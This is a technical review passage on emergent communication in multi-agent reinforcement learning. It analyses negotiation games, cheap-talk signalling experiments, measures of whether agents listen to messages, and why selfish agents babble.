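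A high reward is weak evidence of communication without a baseline in which the agents cannot communicate. In Cao and colleagues' game, two agents divide a pool of items, and each knows only its own values for them. Prosocial pairs, in which both agents are rewarded for the joint total, still obtained 95% of the highest possible joint reward with no channel open. Such pairs can do well with a simple rule, such as giving one agent every item it values at all.

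Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, recommend training the baseline agents from scratch without a channel. Cutting the channel after training can mislead, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input. An agent that has always received messages may perform worse when they are all replaced with zeros, even if the messages never contained anything useful.

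A higher reward than this baseline is strong evidence that communication helps, but an equal reward doesn't prove that the agents aren't communicating. They may use messages to reach an outcome that they could also have reached through a learned convention.

### Predicting private facts from messages

When messages are long strings of symbols, researchers can train a classifier to predict private facts from them. Cao and colleagues trained one on the messages and the item pool to predict each agent's private values and the division the agents accepted. For prosocial pairs, it correctly predicted 81% of the second agent's values but only 26% of the first agent's, against about 20% by chance, so the information in the messages was almost entirely about the second agent.

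Such results need a control for what the classifier could predict without the messages. For selfish pairs, it predicted 94% of the elements of the accepted division both with the messages and from the item pool alone, because these agents proposed taking everything on every turn. Its high accuracy is therefore not evidence that their messages were informative. For prosocial pairs, adding the messages raised its accuracy from 57% to 80%.

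If a classifier can recover the information from the messages, the messages must contain it, though the other agent may not use it. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a better classifier might succeed.

### The causal influence of messages on actions

Causal influence directly measures whether the receiver responds to messages. In each test round, the experimenter tries every possible message while keeping everything else the receiver sees fixed, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. The score is the mutual information between message and action, with each message weighted by how often the sender would send it, averaged over rounds. In the two-box game, if the two lights are equally common and the receiver opens the left box 90% of the time after red and 10% after blue, the influence is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the receiver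 ignored the light.

Holding the rest of the round fixed matters when the receiver has other information. Suppose a sign tells the receiver whether it will be rewarded for opening the full box or the empty one, and each is equally likely. A receiver that uses the light perfectly opens the left box after red in half of all rounds, so the light and the receiver's action appear unrelated overall. But in any one round, changing the light would change which box the receiver opens. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to show why an older measure, which pools all rounds, can miss communication.

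The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) credits the measure to Lowe's group and, independently, to Natasha Jaques and colleagues. It also gives a version for longer exchanges, which measures how much knowing the messages, in addition to the rest of the receiver's history, reduces uncertainty about its actions.

### Messages that correlate with behavior but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signaling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change another agent's behavior. In their experiment, agents showed positive signaling without positive listening.

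Two agents saw a table of payoffs for both of them, sent each other one message and then acted at the same time. Each agent had two, four or eight possible actions. In every round, the experimenters drew new payoffs at random and independently for the two agents, so the agents' interests only partly coincided. The agents learned by REINFORCE, and each used one network to produce both its messages and its actions.

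After training, an agent's message was informative about its own next action. The mutual information between message and action, which researchers call speaker consistency, was far higher than for random messages, where it stayed below 0.02. Two other common measures also suggested communication, and in a plot of one pair's behavior, an agent appeared to announce its next move.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents with scrambled messages. Each agent received a random symbol regardless of what the other sent, so the messages could not help. Speaker consistency hardly changed.

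| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The bottom two rows explain the result. To choose well, the shared network has to sort situations by the action it is about to take. The part that produces messages uses the same features, so its output varies with the action even without training. Using separate networks removes most of the correlation between messages and actions.

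The agents also had little reason to use each other's messages. Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the opponent's action, and leaving out the opponent's message did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the payoff table already contained the relevant information.

Measuring causal influence showed that messages had little or no effect in most games. As Lowe and colleagues calculated it, a message with no effect gets the minimum score, which is 1.386 in the two-action games. The average score in those games was 1.408. Scores were within 2% of the minimum in 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games. Scrambling the messages also barely changed the average reward in the two-action games, from 1.43 to 1.42.

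Measures that examine only the sender, including mutual information between state and message and classifiers applied to messages, therefore fail this test. Any estimate of the receiver's error that assumes the receiver responds optimally also fails. Causal influence and payoffs compared with a properly trained baseline pass. Mutual information between states and actions is reliable only if the receiver has no other source of information about the state, which was not true in these games.

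The mechanism that Lowe and colleagues identified can't arise in the same form in a one-way signaling game, because the sender's only action is its message. The message can still carry unused information, as in the code that groups the extremes.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested for listening among language models that exchanged lists of ten numbers before deciding whether to cooperate. They measured the mutual information between an agent's action and the most frequent number it had received, then compared it with the values they got by shuffling messages between runs. In one-shot games, they found a significant relationship in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and assigned personalities when the agents were instructed to communicate, and in none of 53 when a computer supplied random numbers instead.

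They also found a relationship in 23 of 57 combinations when they told the models simply to output random numbers, so the effect didn't depend on an instruction to communicate. Substituting messages would isolate listening more cleanly than this test does. The second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's, so the first agent's action could be related to the reply only because both reflected the first agent's earlier message.

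## When messages become empty: selfish and prosocial negotiators

In Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, prosocial pairs learned to exchange useful messages, but selfish pairs did not. Many researchers took this as evidence that conflicting rewards prevent trained agents from communicating. A second group later reran the experiment, got a different result for the selfish pairs and proposed another explanation. The game is more complicated than a signaling game because both agents have private information, send messages and act.

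### How the negotiation works

Two agents, A and B, divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game starts with a random pool of zero to five of each item. Each agent gets its own random values for the items, from 0 to 10 per unit, and cannot see its partner's values. The agents take turns, starting with A. On its turn, an agent can end the game by accepting its partner's latest proposal. Otherwise it sends a message and a new proposal stating how many of each item it would keep. Both agents earn nothing if they run out of turns, or if one accepts a proposal that asks for more items than the pool contains.

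A fixed limit of ten turns would favor agent A, which could wait until the ninth turn and then demand almost everything. Agent B would have to accept or get nothing. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues drew a new limit for each game, between 4 and 10 turns and usually close to 7.

The agents have two channels, each of which can be opened or closed separately. The proposal channel shows each agent its partner's proposals, which are binding because the partner can accept them. The symbol channel carries strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. These symbols are cheap talk, so they need not match the sender's proposal. When the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make and accept proposals, but without seeing the ones they accept.

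Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, and prosocial agents earned the total for the pair. Each agent was a neural network that learned by REINFORCE over 500,000 batches of 128 games. Cao and colleagues trained 20 pairs in each condition.

### What the pairs earned

Each score below is a pair's joint reward as a share of the maximum, which the pair earns when every item goes to the agent that values it more.

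| Pair | Turn limit | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Random | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | Random | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Selfish | Always 10 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Prosocial | Always 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With a random turn limit, symbols did not help selfish pairs, which scored 0.75 with them and 0.77 with no channel. Both scores are close to what a pair would get if one agent took everything. An item is worth 5 on average to any one agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more, so giving everything to one agent yields about 73% of the maximum. Cao and colleagues found that when selfish agents had only symbols, one agent would take the whole pool, and which agent did so changed unpredictably during training.

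Selfish pairs did negotiate when they could see each other's proposals. Each agent got more than half of the value it would have gotten from the whole pool, and the two shares were roughly equal. In one game, the pool held 5 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry. Agent A valued each item at 8, 7 and 1 points respectively, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A's first proposal asked for four strawberries, though the pool held only one. By the fourth turn, B was asking for 4 peppers and 1 cherry, which would give B 35 points and A 37. Their total of 72 is 94% of the maximum of 77.

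The same game shows that joint reward does not measure fairness. If A had taken the whole pool, the pair would have earned 76 points, all of them A's.

For prosocial pairs, symbols raised the score only from 0.95 to 0.99, because a simple rule already works well without a channel. If one agent keeps every type of item it values at 5 or more and its partner accepts, the pair earns about 93% of the maximum on average. Closing the channels also doesn't block all information, since agents in such games can learn to exchange it through the number of turns they take, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out.

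The gain from symbols was small, but it cut the remaining loss from 5% of the maximum to 1%. Results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 0.11 to 0.02. When every game had ten turns, the gain for prosocial agents was larger, from 0.85 to 0.95.

The ten-turn results for selfish pairs are harder to interpret. Their score rose from 0.23 with no channel to 0.74 with symbols. Even if every item went to the agent that valued it less, a pair would average about 0.47, so a score of 0.23 suggests that many games ended without a valid deal. Symbols may have helped the agents reach deals without revealing anything about their values, since 0.74 is again close to the score when one agent takes everything. Retraining the pairs with scrambled messages, as Lowe and colleagues did in their own games, would show whether the content of the messages mattered.

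### What the messages revealed

Cao and colleagues' classifier predicted B's private values with only 25% accuracy from the messages of selfish pairs, compared with 81% for prosocial pairs and 20% by chance. Most messages from selfish pairs repeated one symbol, whatever was in the pool.

In prosocial pairs, only B sent useful messages. A could then compare B's values with its own and propose a better division.

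One example shows how this worked and why the gain was small. The pool held 4 peppers, 5 cherries and 1 strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 1, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 9, while agent B valued them at 7, 0 and 10. Agent A first proposed to keep the cherries and the strawberry. After B's message, it proposed to keep only the cherries and leave the strawberry to B. This raised the pair's total only from 72 to 73, because B valued the strawberry just one point more than A did.

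Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, one or five of them prosocial, and then tested it with the prosocial members. Name tags generally helped a selfish agent, in one condition raising its own reward from 0.81 to 0.96 of the maximum. Agents developed an informative code only when a prosocial agent met five prosocial partners without name tags, and even then different partners used the symbols differently. Cao and colleagues suspect that name tags made messages less necessary by letting agents recognize prosocial partners directly.

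### Two explanations for the selfish result

Cao and colleagues suggest that the selfish agents' interests were too far apart for communication. They cite Crawford and Sobel as showing that no communication should be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. That is true only when the divergence exceeds a threshold, so a conflict of interest alone doesn't explain empty messages.

It is also unclear whether the negotiation game is above such a threshold. The agents compete for items, but both can gain if each trades items it values little for items it values more. No single bias b describes this mixture of conflicting and shared interests, so the formula for the number of intervals doesn't apply.

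Cao and colleagues' other explanation is that the agents could not punish lies because they had no memory of earlier games. An agent whose messages misrepresented its proposal would face no consequences in the next game. The researchers conjecture that repeated play would make cheap talk more credible.

Trained agents can learn to retaliate. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a learning rule that takes into account how an agent's behavior affects its opponent's future choices. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, agents trained with this rule learned something close to tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. This result concerns the agents' actions, not the honesty of their messages. The paper also used a version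 of the negotiation game, but the agents' values were public, so messages had no private values to reveal.

### A second attempt at the experiment

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the selfish version of the game in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. The original code was not public, so they consulted Cao's group and spent several weeks trying to match its results. They largely succeeded when proposals were visible, with the agents dividing the value almost evenly and A slightly ahead.

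When the agents had only symbols in the original experiment, A and B alternated in taking everything, so their average rewards looked fairly even. In the new experiment, A consistently took nearly everything, both with only symbols and with no channel. B had dominated with no channel in the original experiment. Noukhovitch and colleagues consider A's dominance more plausible because A moves first, and they found that random turn limits did not remove this advantage.

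Both groups therefore found that selfish agents failed to negotiate through symbols, but they disagree about what the agents did instead. Joint reward doesn't show which group is right, because it is about 0.73 whether one agent always takes everything or the two alternate.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then tested whether the agents were unable to learn a code. They replaced the symbols with a mask that let an agent reveal or hide each of the three numbers in its proposal. Revealing everything required only three "on" settings, which is much easier to learn than a code of arbitrary symbols. B tended to reveal its proposals, but A learned to hide all of its own, and A continued to dominate.

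This made sense for A, which got nearly everything when its proposals were hidden but only about half when they were visible. B could have rejected proposals it couldn't see, but Noukhovitch and colleagues found that it learned too easily to accept whatever A proposed. They conclude that we shouldn't expect an agent to learn to communicate when it has nothing to gain from it.

Unlike cheap talk, the mask lets an agent hide a number but not lie about one. The test is good evidence that A benefited from concealment, but it doesn't prove that the same incentive explains the empty symbols. They might also be empty because the agents failed to develop a code.

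Noukhovitch and colleagues next changed how the game ended, but kept the agents selfish and drew their values from the same random process. Instead of accepting a proposal, an agent now had to repeat its opponent's last proposal exactly to end the game. Without a channel, both agents now did equally badly. When they could send symbols, both earned clearly more, although their rewards fluctuated during training and their total remained low.

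This result shows that selfish agents can learn to use free symbols in a negotiation. It is weaker evidence about why they failed in the original game, because the new rule also gave them a problem to solve together. A proposal is three numbers from 0 to 5, so there are 216 possibilities, and the agents had to match one they couldn't see. A message describing the sender's proposal could help them do this without revealing the sender's values. The increase in reward shows that the messages helped, but not which kind of information they carried.

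### Three causes of babbling and how to tell them apart

Selfish agents may end up babbling (sending messages that carry no information) because their interests conflict too much, because one of them does better without communicating, or because they failed to learn a code. Changing the experiment should affect the agents differently depending on the cause.

| Cause of babbling | Change to make | Expected result |
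|---|---|---|
| Too much conflict | Raise the reward weight β in small steps, in a game where neither agent profits from silence | Messages become informative once β is high enough |
| One agent does better in silence | Change the rules so that silence is bad for both agents, without changing β | Messages become informative although the agents are still selfish |
| Failure to learn a code | Train the same agents on fully shared rewards | Messages remain empty |

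Cao and colleagues tested only the two ends of the β scale, 0 and 1. Their prosocial pairs show that the networks and training method could produce a useful code when rewards were shared. But an agent that earns the pair's total has no conflict of interest with its partner and gains nothing by keeping it uninformed. Comparing selfish and prosocial pairs therefore can't show whether the selfish pairs' messages became empty because their interests conflicted too much or because agents gained by withholding information.

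To tell whether an agent benefits from staying silent, an experimenter has to compare that agent's own reward with and without full disclosure. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' version of the game, disclosure helped B and hurt A. The new ending rule removed A's advantage in staying silent, and communication then appeared at β = 0. This result and the success of selfish agents in a separate circular game they designed are both evidence against the view that selfish rewards alone made the original messages empty. However, the new rule also required the agents to match proposals, which weakens the evidence from negotiation.

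Agents can fail to learn to communicate even when their rewards don't conflict. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), a sender and a receiver each saw their own picture of a handwritten digit. The sender chose one of 20 messages, and both agents earned a reward of 1 if the receiver then named the sum of the two digits. With ordinary training, none of 50 runs produced useful communication. The average reward was 0.1, which a receiver can get by reading its own digit and guessing the other.

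A slight improvement in the messages may not be enough to escape babbling. Suppose the prize in the two-box game is on the left 60% of the time, and the sender flashes red 55% of the time when the prize is on the left and 45% of the time when it is on the right. The probability that the prize is on the left is then about 65% after red and about 55% after blue. The receiver should open the left box either way, so the sender gets no reward for making its signal clearer. Many training methods also reward randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the sender back toward babbling.

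Eccles and colleagues overcame the problem by adding two training incentives, neither of which specified what a message should mean. One encouraged the sender to use different messages in different situations, and the other encouraged the receiver to change its behavior in response to messages. The sender's incentive alone produced useful communication in 98% of runs, the receiver's alone in 88%, and the two together in all 50 runs.

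Another experiment used a search game in which one agent could see treasure and the other could reach it. Adding both incentives raised the share of runs that beat every run without a communication channel from 28% to 94%. A pair that babbles under shared rewards may therefore be able to communicate but unable to discover a code by itself.

During training on the digit task, Eccles and colleagues estimated how much each agent could gain from the channel. For the receiver, they compared the best possible response to the current messages with the best response without messages. For the sender, they compared the best possible messages for the current receiver with random ones. Under ordinary training, both potential gains stayed low, so neither agent had much reason to change first. When the receiver had an incentive to listen, the sender's potential gain rose first and the receiver's followed.

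The same measurements could help diagnose babbling between selfish agents. An experimenter could also start them with an informative code and continue training them on their own rewards. If they kept using the code, the earlier babbling probably came from a failure to find it. If they stopped using it, their incentives would be the likelier cause.

Added incentives can make these causes harder to separate when the agents are selfish. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of agents in two games where individuals could gain at the group's expense. Each agent sent a symbol at every step. Agents trained only on their own game rewards hardly used these symbols to coordinate. Adding a reward for messages that changed other agents' actions increased both coordination and group rewards.

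In one of the games, the best results came when the part of the network that produced messages was trained only on this influence reward, not on the reward from the game itself. That part was therefore not rewarded for doing well in the game and had no direct incentive to mislead. The experiment shows that agents can communicate when their actions are trained on competing rewards, but not that they will do so when those rewards also train their messages. Jaques and colleagues add that repeated interaction may have kept messages useful, because an agent that sent unreliable ones would lose influence over time.

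When Eccles and colleagues rewarded the sender for influencing the receiver in the digit task, they again found no useful communication in 50 runs. They suggest that the most influential message for a given receiver need not depend on what the sender sees. A sender could therefore earn the reward by repeating one symbol that influenced the receiver, whatever its digit was.

### When messages have nothing useful to add

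Some agents have no use for messages, whatever their rewards. Lowe and colleagues found no communication in any game they tried where the payoffs stayed the same from round to round. Each agent could adapt directly to its opponent's actions, so a message would have told it little.

*Sharing is caring* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2026) illustrates the same problem in a supply-chain experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a factory agent and a retailer agent separately. The factory could report its stock truthfully, report a random number or report nothing. In three conditions the type of report was fixed, and in a fourth the factory chose it. Wang and colleagues describe the random reports as lies, but they are closer to babbling because they were unrelated to the true stock.

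When demand was high and each agent had its own reward, the type of report made almost no difference. The agents' combined reward was 1,317 with truthful reports, 1,323 with no reports and 1,335 with random ones. Wang and colleagues explain that high demand left the agents little room to change their strategy. When demand was low, truthful reports helped both agents substantially.

The reports in this experiment had a fixed meaning, and the experimenters usually decided whether they were true, so it did not replicate the negotiation experiment. No direct replication of either group's results with selfish agents appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The survey *Emergent Language* nevertheless treats as a general rule that agents will not learn to communicate if they dominate without communicating.

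## Informativeness at graded levels of bias

Two groups kept every agent selfish and increased the conflict between them in steps, whereas Cao and colleagues compared only the two extremes of selfish and shared rewards. Condorelli and Furlan use the six-state version of Crawford and Sobel's game, where theory gives an exact upper limit on communication at each level of bias. Noukhovitch and colleagues train neural networks on a circular version, in which the bias can grow until the agents' interests are completely opposed.

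### Six states and 101 levels of bias

Condorelli and Furlan trained 1,000 pairs of tabular Q-learners at each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5. Each pair had six messages, enough to give every state its own. The agents couldn't condition their choices on earlier rounds, because the experiment was meant to represent a large population whose members meet anonymously. A receiver therefore couldn't punish a sender for an earlier lie.

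Wherever theory allowed an informative equilibrium, the agents' messages conveyed a substantial amount of information, and the amount fell as the bias rose. In nearly all runs, the sender ended up dividing the states into groups of consecutive states. The paper shows the most common pair of policies at five biases, and each pair was an exact equilibrium. These results are evidence against Cao and colleagues' conjecture that selfish agents need repeated play to make cheap talk credible, at least in a game this simple.

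Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the agents settled either on the most informative equilibrium or on the one just below it. How much this finding rules out depends on how many equilibria there are. Checking every possible grouping of the six states, to see whether any sender would gain by claiming to be in a neighboring group, gives these counts:

| Bias b | Partition equilibria | Most informative | Next most informative |
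|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 10 | Every state separate | Only 0.8 and 1 share a message |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 4 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 3 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0; 0.2 to 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | All states together (babbling) |

At bias levels between 0.1 and 0.15, the agents avoided two of the four equilibria, including babbling. Between 0.2 and 0.3 there are only two equilibria, so agents in equilibrium had little alternative. The evidence that they favor informative codes is therefore strongest at the lower end of the range.

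The results also support the prediction that messages should be vaguest about high states. Above a bias of 0.05, every group in a partition equilibrium is at least as large as the group below it, so agents that settle on one of these equilibria describe low states at least as finely as high ones. Condorelli and Furlan did not test a sender that wants lower actions. For tabular learners, the outcome would be a mirror image, because the two games differ only in how the states and actions are labeled, and the learners' tables have no built-in order.

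### Falling short when honesty is still possible

In theory, the sender can reveal every state when the bias is below 0.1, but the agents did so only when it was close to zero. As the bias rose, they used less and less informative codes. By about 0.05, they had reached the code that separates 0, pairs 0.2 with 0.4, and groups 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In theory, they didn't need to fall back on this code until the bias exceeded 0.1. It removes 86% of the variance, compared with 100% for full revelation, and just above a bias of 0.05 it is only the sixth most informative of the ten partition equilibria.

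Condorelli and Furlan noticed that the sender's average payoff changes more smoothly than the receiver's as the bias grows. They suggest that the agents switch codes when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between two equilibria. But the sender can't be nearly indifferent in terms of average payoff. With squared losses, the sender's expected loss in equilibrium is the receiver's loss plus b², where b is the bias, so moving to a vaguer code lowers both agents' average payoffs by the same amount, whatever the bias. The sender's curve probably looks smoother because the b² term also lowers it steadily as the bias grows.

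A sender can, however, be nearly indifferent between two messages in a particular state. Suppose the bias is 0.075 and every state has its own message. In state 0.4, the sender's ideal action is 0.475. If the sender reports the state honestly, the receiver takes action 0.4 and the sender's loss is 0.0056. If it claims that the state is 0.6, the receiver takes action 0.6 and the loss is 0.0156. Honesty is better by only 0.01. In general, the advantage of honesty is 0.04 − 0.4b, where b is the bias, and it reaches zero at a bias of 0.1.

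An advantage this small is easy to lose while the agents are still exploring. If the softmax temperature is 0.02, the sender claims the next state up about 37% of the time. A receiver that hears "0.4" is then often facing a state of 0.2, so the average state behind the message is about 0.33 and the best available action is 0.3. Similarly, the best response to "0.6" is now 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 can therefore get 0.5, which is very close to its ideal, by sending "0.6". Exaggeration that began as random error now earns the sender a higher reward than honesty, and the honest code starts to break down.

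The three-message code withstands the same amount of noise. At a bias of 0.075, the sender in state 0 is the most tempted to exaggerate. If it is honest, the receiver chooses action 0. If it sends the middle message, the receiver chooses 0.3, which is much higher than the sender wants. Honesty gives it 0.045 more reward, so it sends the middle message only about 10% of the time. The receiver's best actions are still 0, 0.3 and 0.8, and no sender has a new reason to lie.

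| At b = 0.075 and a temperature of 0.02 | Every state separate | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest advantage of honesty | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| How often the most tempted sender exaggerates | About 37% | About 10% |
| Do the receiver's best actions change? | Yes | No |

Condorelli and Furlan do not make this calculation, which simplifies their experiment by assuming that the receiver responds optimally to the sender's current behavior. But it explains why agents might abandon a code well before it stops being an equilibrium. It also explains why they would move to a vaguer code instead of babbling, since vaguer codes leave larger gaps between the receiver's actions and make exaggeration less attractive.

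### Why the selection arguments miss this

The usual arguments for the most informative equilibrium don't predict this shortfall. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, starts players near an equilibrium and lets them repeatedly switch to their best responses. The equilibrium is stable if players return to it after any sufficiently small disturbance. Under certain conditions on the sender's bias, the only stable equilibrium is the one with the most actions. But a sender that exaggerates 37% of the time is a large disturbance. Exploration can push learners too far from an equilibrium to return, even when it is stable in Gordon's sense.

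Chen and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish between the two codes either. With six states, both full revelation and the three-message code give state 0 its own message, and the receiver responds to it with 0. The sender in that state would gain nothing by identifying itself, so both codes pass. The agents' choice of the vaguer code is a reason not to assume that agents communicate as much as possible, but it doesn't contradict the test.

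### Exploration, vocabulary and payoffs

The agents came closer to the most informative equilibrium when slower temperature decay made them explore for longer. Condorelli and Furlan tried nine combinations of learning rate and temperature decay, and the main pattern held in all of them. Policies settled after about 200,000 interactions with the fastest decay and about 3.2 million with the slowest.

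Slower decay prolongs exploration, which may be what makes honest codes break down, but it also gives the agents many more rounds at low temperatures, when they make few random choices and can learn from small differences in payoff. They may use that time to rebuild distinctions they lost earlier. Whatever the mechanism, the improvement shows that incentives alone don't explain the shortfall below 0.1, because only the learning procedure changed, not the agents' rewards.

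Vocabulary size mattered only when it was too small for the best code. With nine messages instead of six, learning was slower, but the agents reached similar outcomes, as theory predicts. With three messages, they couldn't reveal every state, and they tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium possible. At small biases, the best three-message code pairs neighboring states and removes 91% of the variance. Above a bias of 0.1, no equilibrium needs more than three messages, so the limit did no harm, and the results were less noisy because the agents had less to learn.

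Increasing the number of actions from 11 to 21 also made little difference to the agents' behavior. With nine actions, the main pattern held, but the results are harder to compare with theory because the receiver may have two equally good responses to the same message.

Condorelli and Furlan also varied the number of states. The largest bias that allows full revelation is 0.25 with three states and 0.0625 with nine. Their conclusions held in both versions, though the nine-state results were noisier. They attribute the noise to the larger tables, because the agents visit each entry less often before exploration ends.

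The agents behaved much as they did with squared losses when losses were proportional to the error or to its fourth power, which punishes large errors far more heavily. Communication also stayed roughly in line with the most optimistic prediction when some states were more likely than others, although in one version, where low states were the most common, the receiver did worse than it would have under babbling.

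According to the paper's conclusion, communication is as informative as in the most informative equilibrium. The abstract is more accurate because it limits the claim to intermediate biases, where communication matches either that equilibrium or the second-best one. The paper first appeared in October 2023 and was last revised in October 2024. Furlan lists it as a working paper on a University of Warwick web page.

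### A conflict measured in degrees

Noukhovitch and colleagues placed the two agents' targets on a circle because they wanted a scale that runs from shared to opposed interests. Targets on opposite sides of the circle represent fully opposed interests, which a bias on a line can't produce.

In each round, the sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target is b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and chooses a point. Each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its target, measured the shorter way round. For example, if b is 60° and the sender's target is at 100°, the receiver's target is at 160°. If the receiver chooses 120°, the sender's loss is 20° and the receiver's is 40°.

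At a bias of 0°, the agents have the same target. At 180°, every degree that the action moves toward one target takes it a degree away from the other, so the agents' losses always add up to 180°. Without useful messages, the distance from the receiver's choice to either target is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180°, so each agent loses 90° on average, which is the no-communication baseline. The receiver has no other source of information about the targets, so an average loss below 90° for either agent is evidence that the messages are informative.

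Both agents were small neural networks with two hidden layers. The sender learned by REINFORCE, with a bonus for randomness, and the receiver learned by adjusting its network directly to reduce its own loss. Training lasted 7,500 batches of 64 rounds each. The vocabulary had 64, 128 or 256 symbols, so the agents could in principle have specified a target to within a few degrees.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested biases of 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120°, 150° and 180°. The lowest total loss they could find rose with the bias. At the smaller biases, selfish agents clearly did better than the baseline without any special incentive to communicate. By 120°, information transfer was negligible and erratic. At 180°, the messages were uninformative after some instability early in training. Even at 0°, the agents did not reach a perfect score, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of symbols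 and unstable training.

### How much the total loss reveals

A rising total loss doesn't by itself show that messages are becoming less informative. The two targets are separated by the bias, b degrees, so the two losses always add up to at least b. If the sender revealed its target perfectly at every bias and the receiver always chose its own target, the total loss would still rise from 0° to 60° to 120° at biases of 0°, 60° and 120°.

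A better measure is the share of the possible saving that the agents achieve. Babbling gives a total of 180°, so communication can save at most 180° − b:

share of possible saving = (180° − total loss) / (180° − b)

A total loss of 90°, for instance, would mean that the agents had achieved half of the possible reduction in loss when their interests coincide, but three quarters of it at a bias of 60°. The same total loss can therefore reflect better communication under greater conflict.

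This objection does not undermine the result at 120°, where perfect information could still have saved 60° and the agents saved almost none of it. So the experiment provides evidence that communication weakens under strong conflict. It provides much less support for the stronger claim by Noukhovitch and colleagues that information transfer is proportional to cooperation, because part of that relationship comes from the geometry of the circle.

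At a bias of 180°, the agents' total loss is 180° whatever they do, so it cannot show whether they communicated. The evidence that communication failed there has to come from each agent's own loss, which Noukhovitch and colleagues also plot.

### Choosing the best of 100 settings

For each level of bias, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of vocabulary size, learning rates, network sizes and exploration bonuses. They trained five pairs of agents with each combination, averaged the results, and reported the combination with the lowest total loss.

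This procedure suits the question of whether selfish agents can learn to communicate at all, because one setting in which they reliably do is enough to refute earlier work suggesting that they couldn't. The procedure also makes the failure at 120° more convincing, because 100 attempts produced nothing much better.

The reported curve is a poor guide to what selfish agents usually do. The researchers selected settings by the agents' joint result, which neither agent was trying to improve. An agent that could choose its own learning rate would pick the one that reduced its own loss, perhaps while increasing its partner's. The best setting also differs from one bias to the next, so the curve shows how well the agents can do after tuning, not how one fixed pair responds to growing conflict. Condorelli and Furlan, by contrast, keep the settings fixed and show the spread of 1,000 runs.

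Choosing the lowest of 100 noisy averages also makes communication look better than it is, especially at high biases, where there is little real improvement to find. The shaded bands around the reported curves show the variation across the five runs but do not correct for this selection. Noukhovitch and colleagues partly address the problem by also plotting all 100 settings at every bias except 180°. They find that the two agents usually do about equally well, with the receiver slightly ahead.

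The paper describes the test targets as 100 evenly spaced points between 0° and 180°, which is only half of the circle. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, it could make the selection problem worse, because a babbling pair can then beat the baseline by luck. At a bias of 120°, a receiver that always chose 150° would have a total loss of 130° on those targets, compared with 230° for one that always chose 330°. Averaging five runs would reduce the effect of such luck, but picking the best of 100 settings would restore some of it.

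### The circle has no informative equilibrium to reach

Noukhovitch and colleagues write that their results match those of Crawford and Sobel, in that communication generally declines as bias grows and fails beyond some level of bias. But Crawford and Sobel's results are about equilibria on a line, and Noukhovitch and colleagues state that they did not work out the equilibria of the circular game. The following argument, which is not in their paper, shows that their game has no informative equilibrium at any bias strictly between 0° and 180°.

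If there is one, the receiver responds to the symbols with two or more different actions, placed around the circle. In each round, the sender chooses the symbol that leads to the action nearest its own target, so the boundary between two neighboring actions is halfway between them.

For any action, let g be the gap to the action behind it and h the gap to the action ahead, where "ahead" is the direction from the sender's target to the receiver's. The sender induces this action when its target is anywhere from g/2 behind it to h/2 ahead. The midpoint of that range is (h − g)/4 ahead of the action. The receiver's target is always b further ahead, so the midpoint of the receiver's range is (h − g)/4 + b ahead of the action.

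The receiver's best choice is the middle of its own range. It has no reason to change its action only if that middle is where the action already is, so that (h − g)/4 + b = 0, or:

h = g − 4b

Each gap must therefore be 4b smaller than the one before it. This is impossible on a circle, because after one full turn we return to the first gap, which would have to be smaller than itself. For example, with a bias of 10°, gaps of 160°, 120° and 80° between three actions add up to 360° and shrink by 40° each time, but the next gap is the 160° one again, and it would have to be 40°.

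At a bias of 0°, the contradiction disappears because all the gaps can be equal, so evenly spaced actions form an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's partition equilibria depend on the line having ends. The intervals can keep changing in length because the lowest has no neighbor below it and the highest has none above.

The argument requires a finite vocabulary, which the experiment used, and a receiver that gives one definite response to each symbol, which Noukhovitch and colleagues built into theirs. It still holds if several symbols lead to the same action, because an action that is best after each of them is also best after all of them are pooled.

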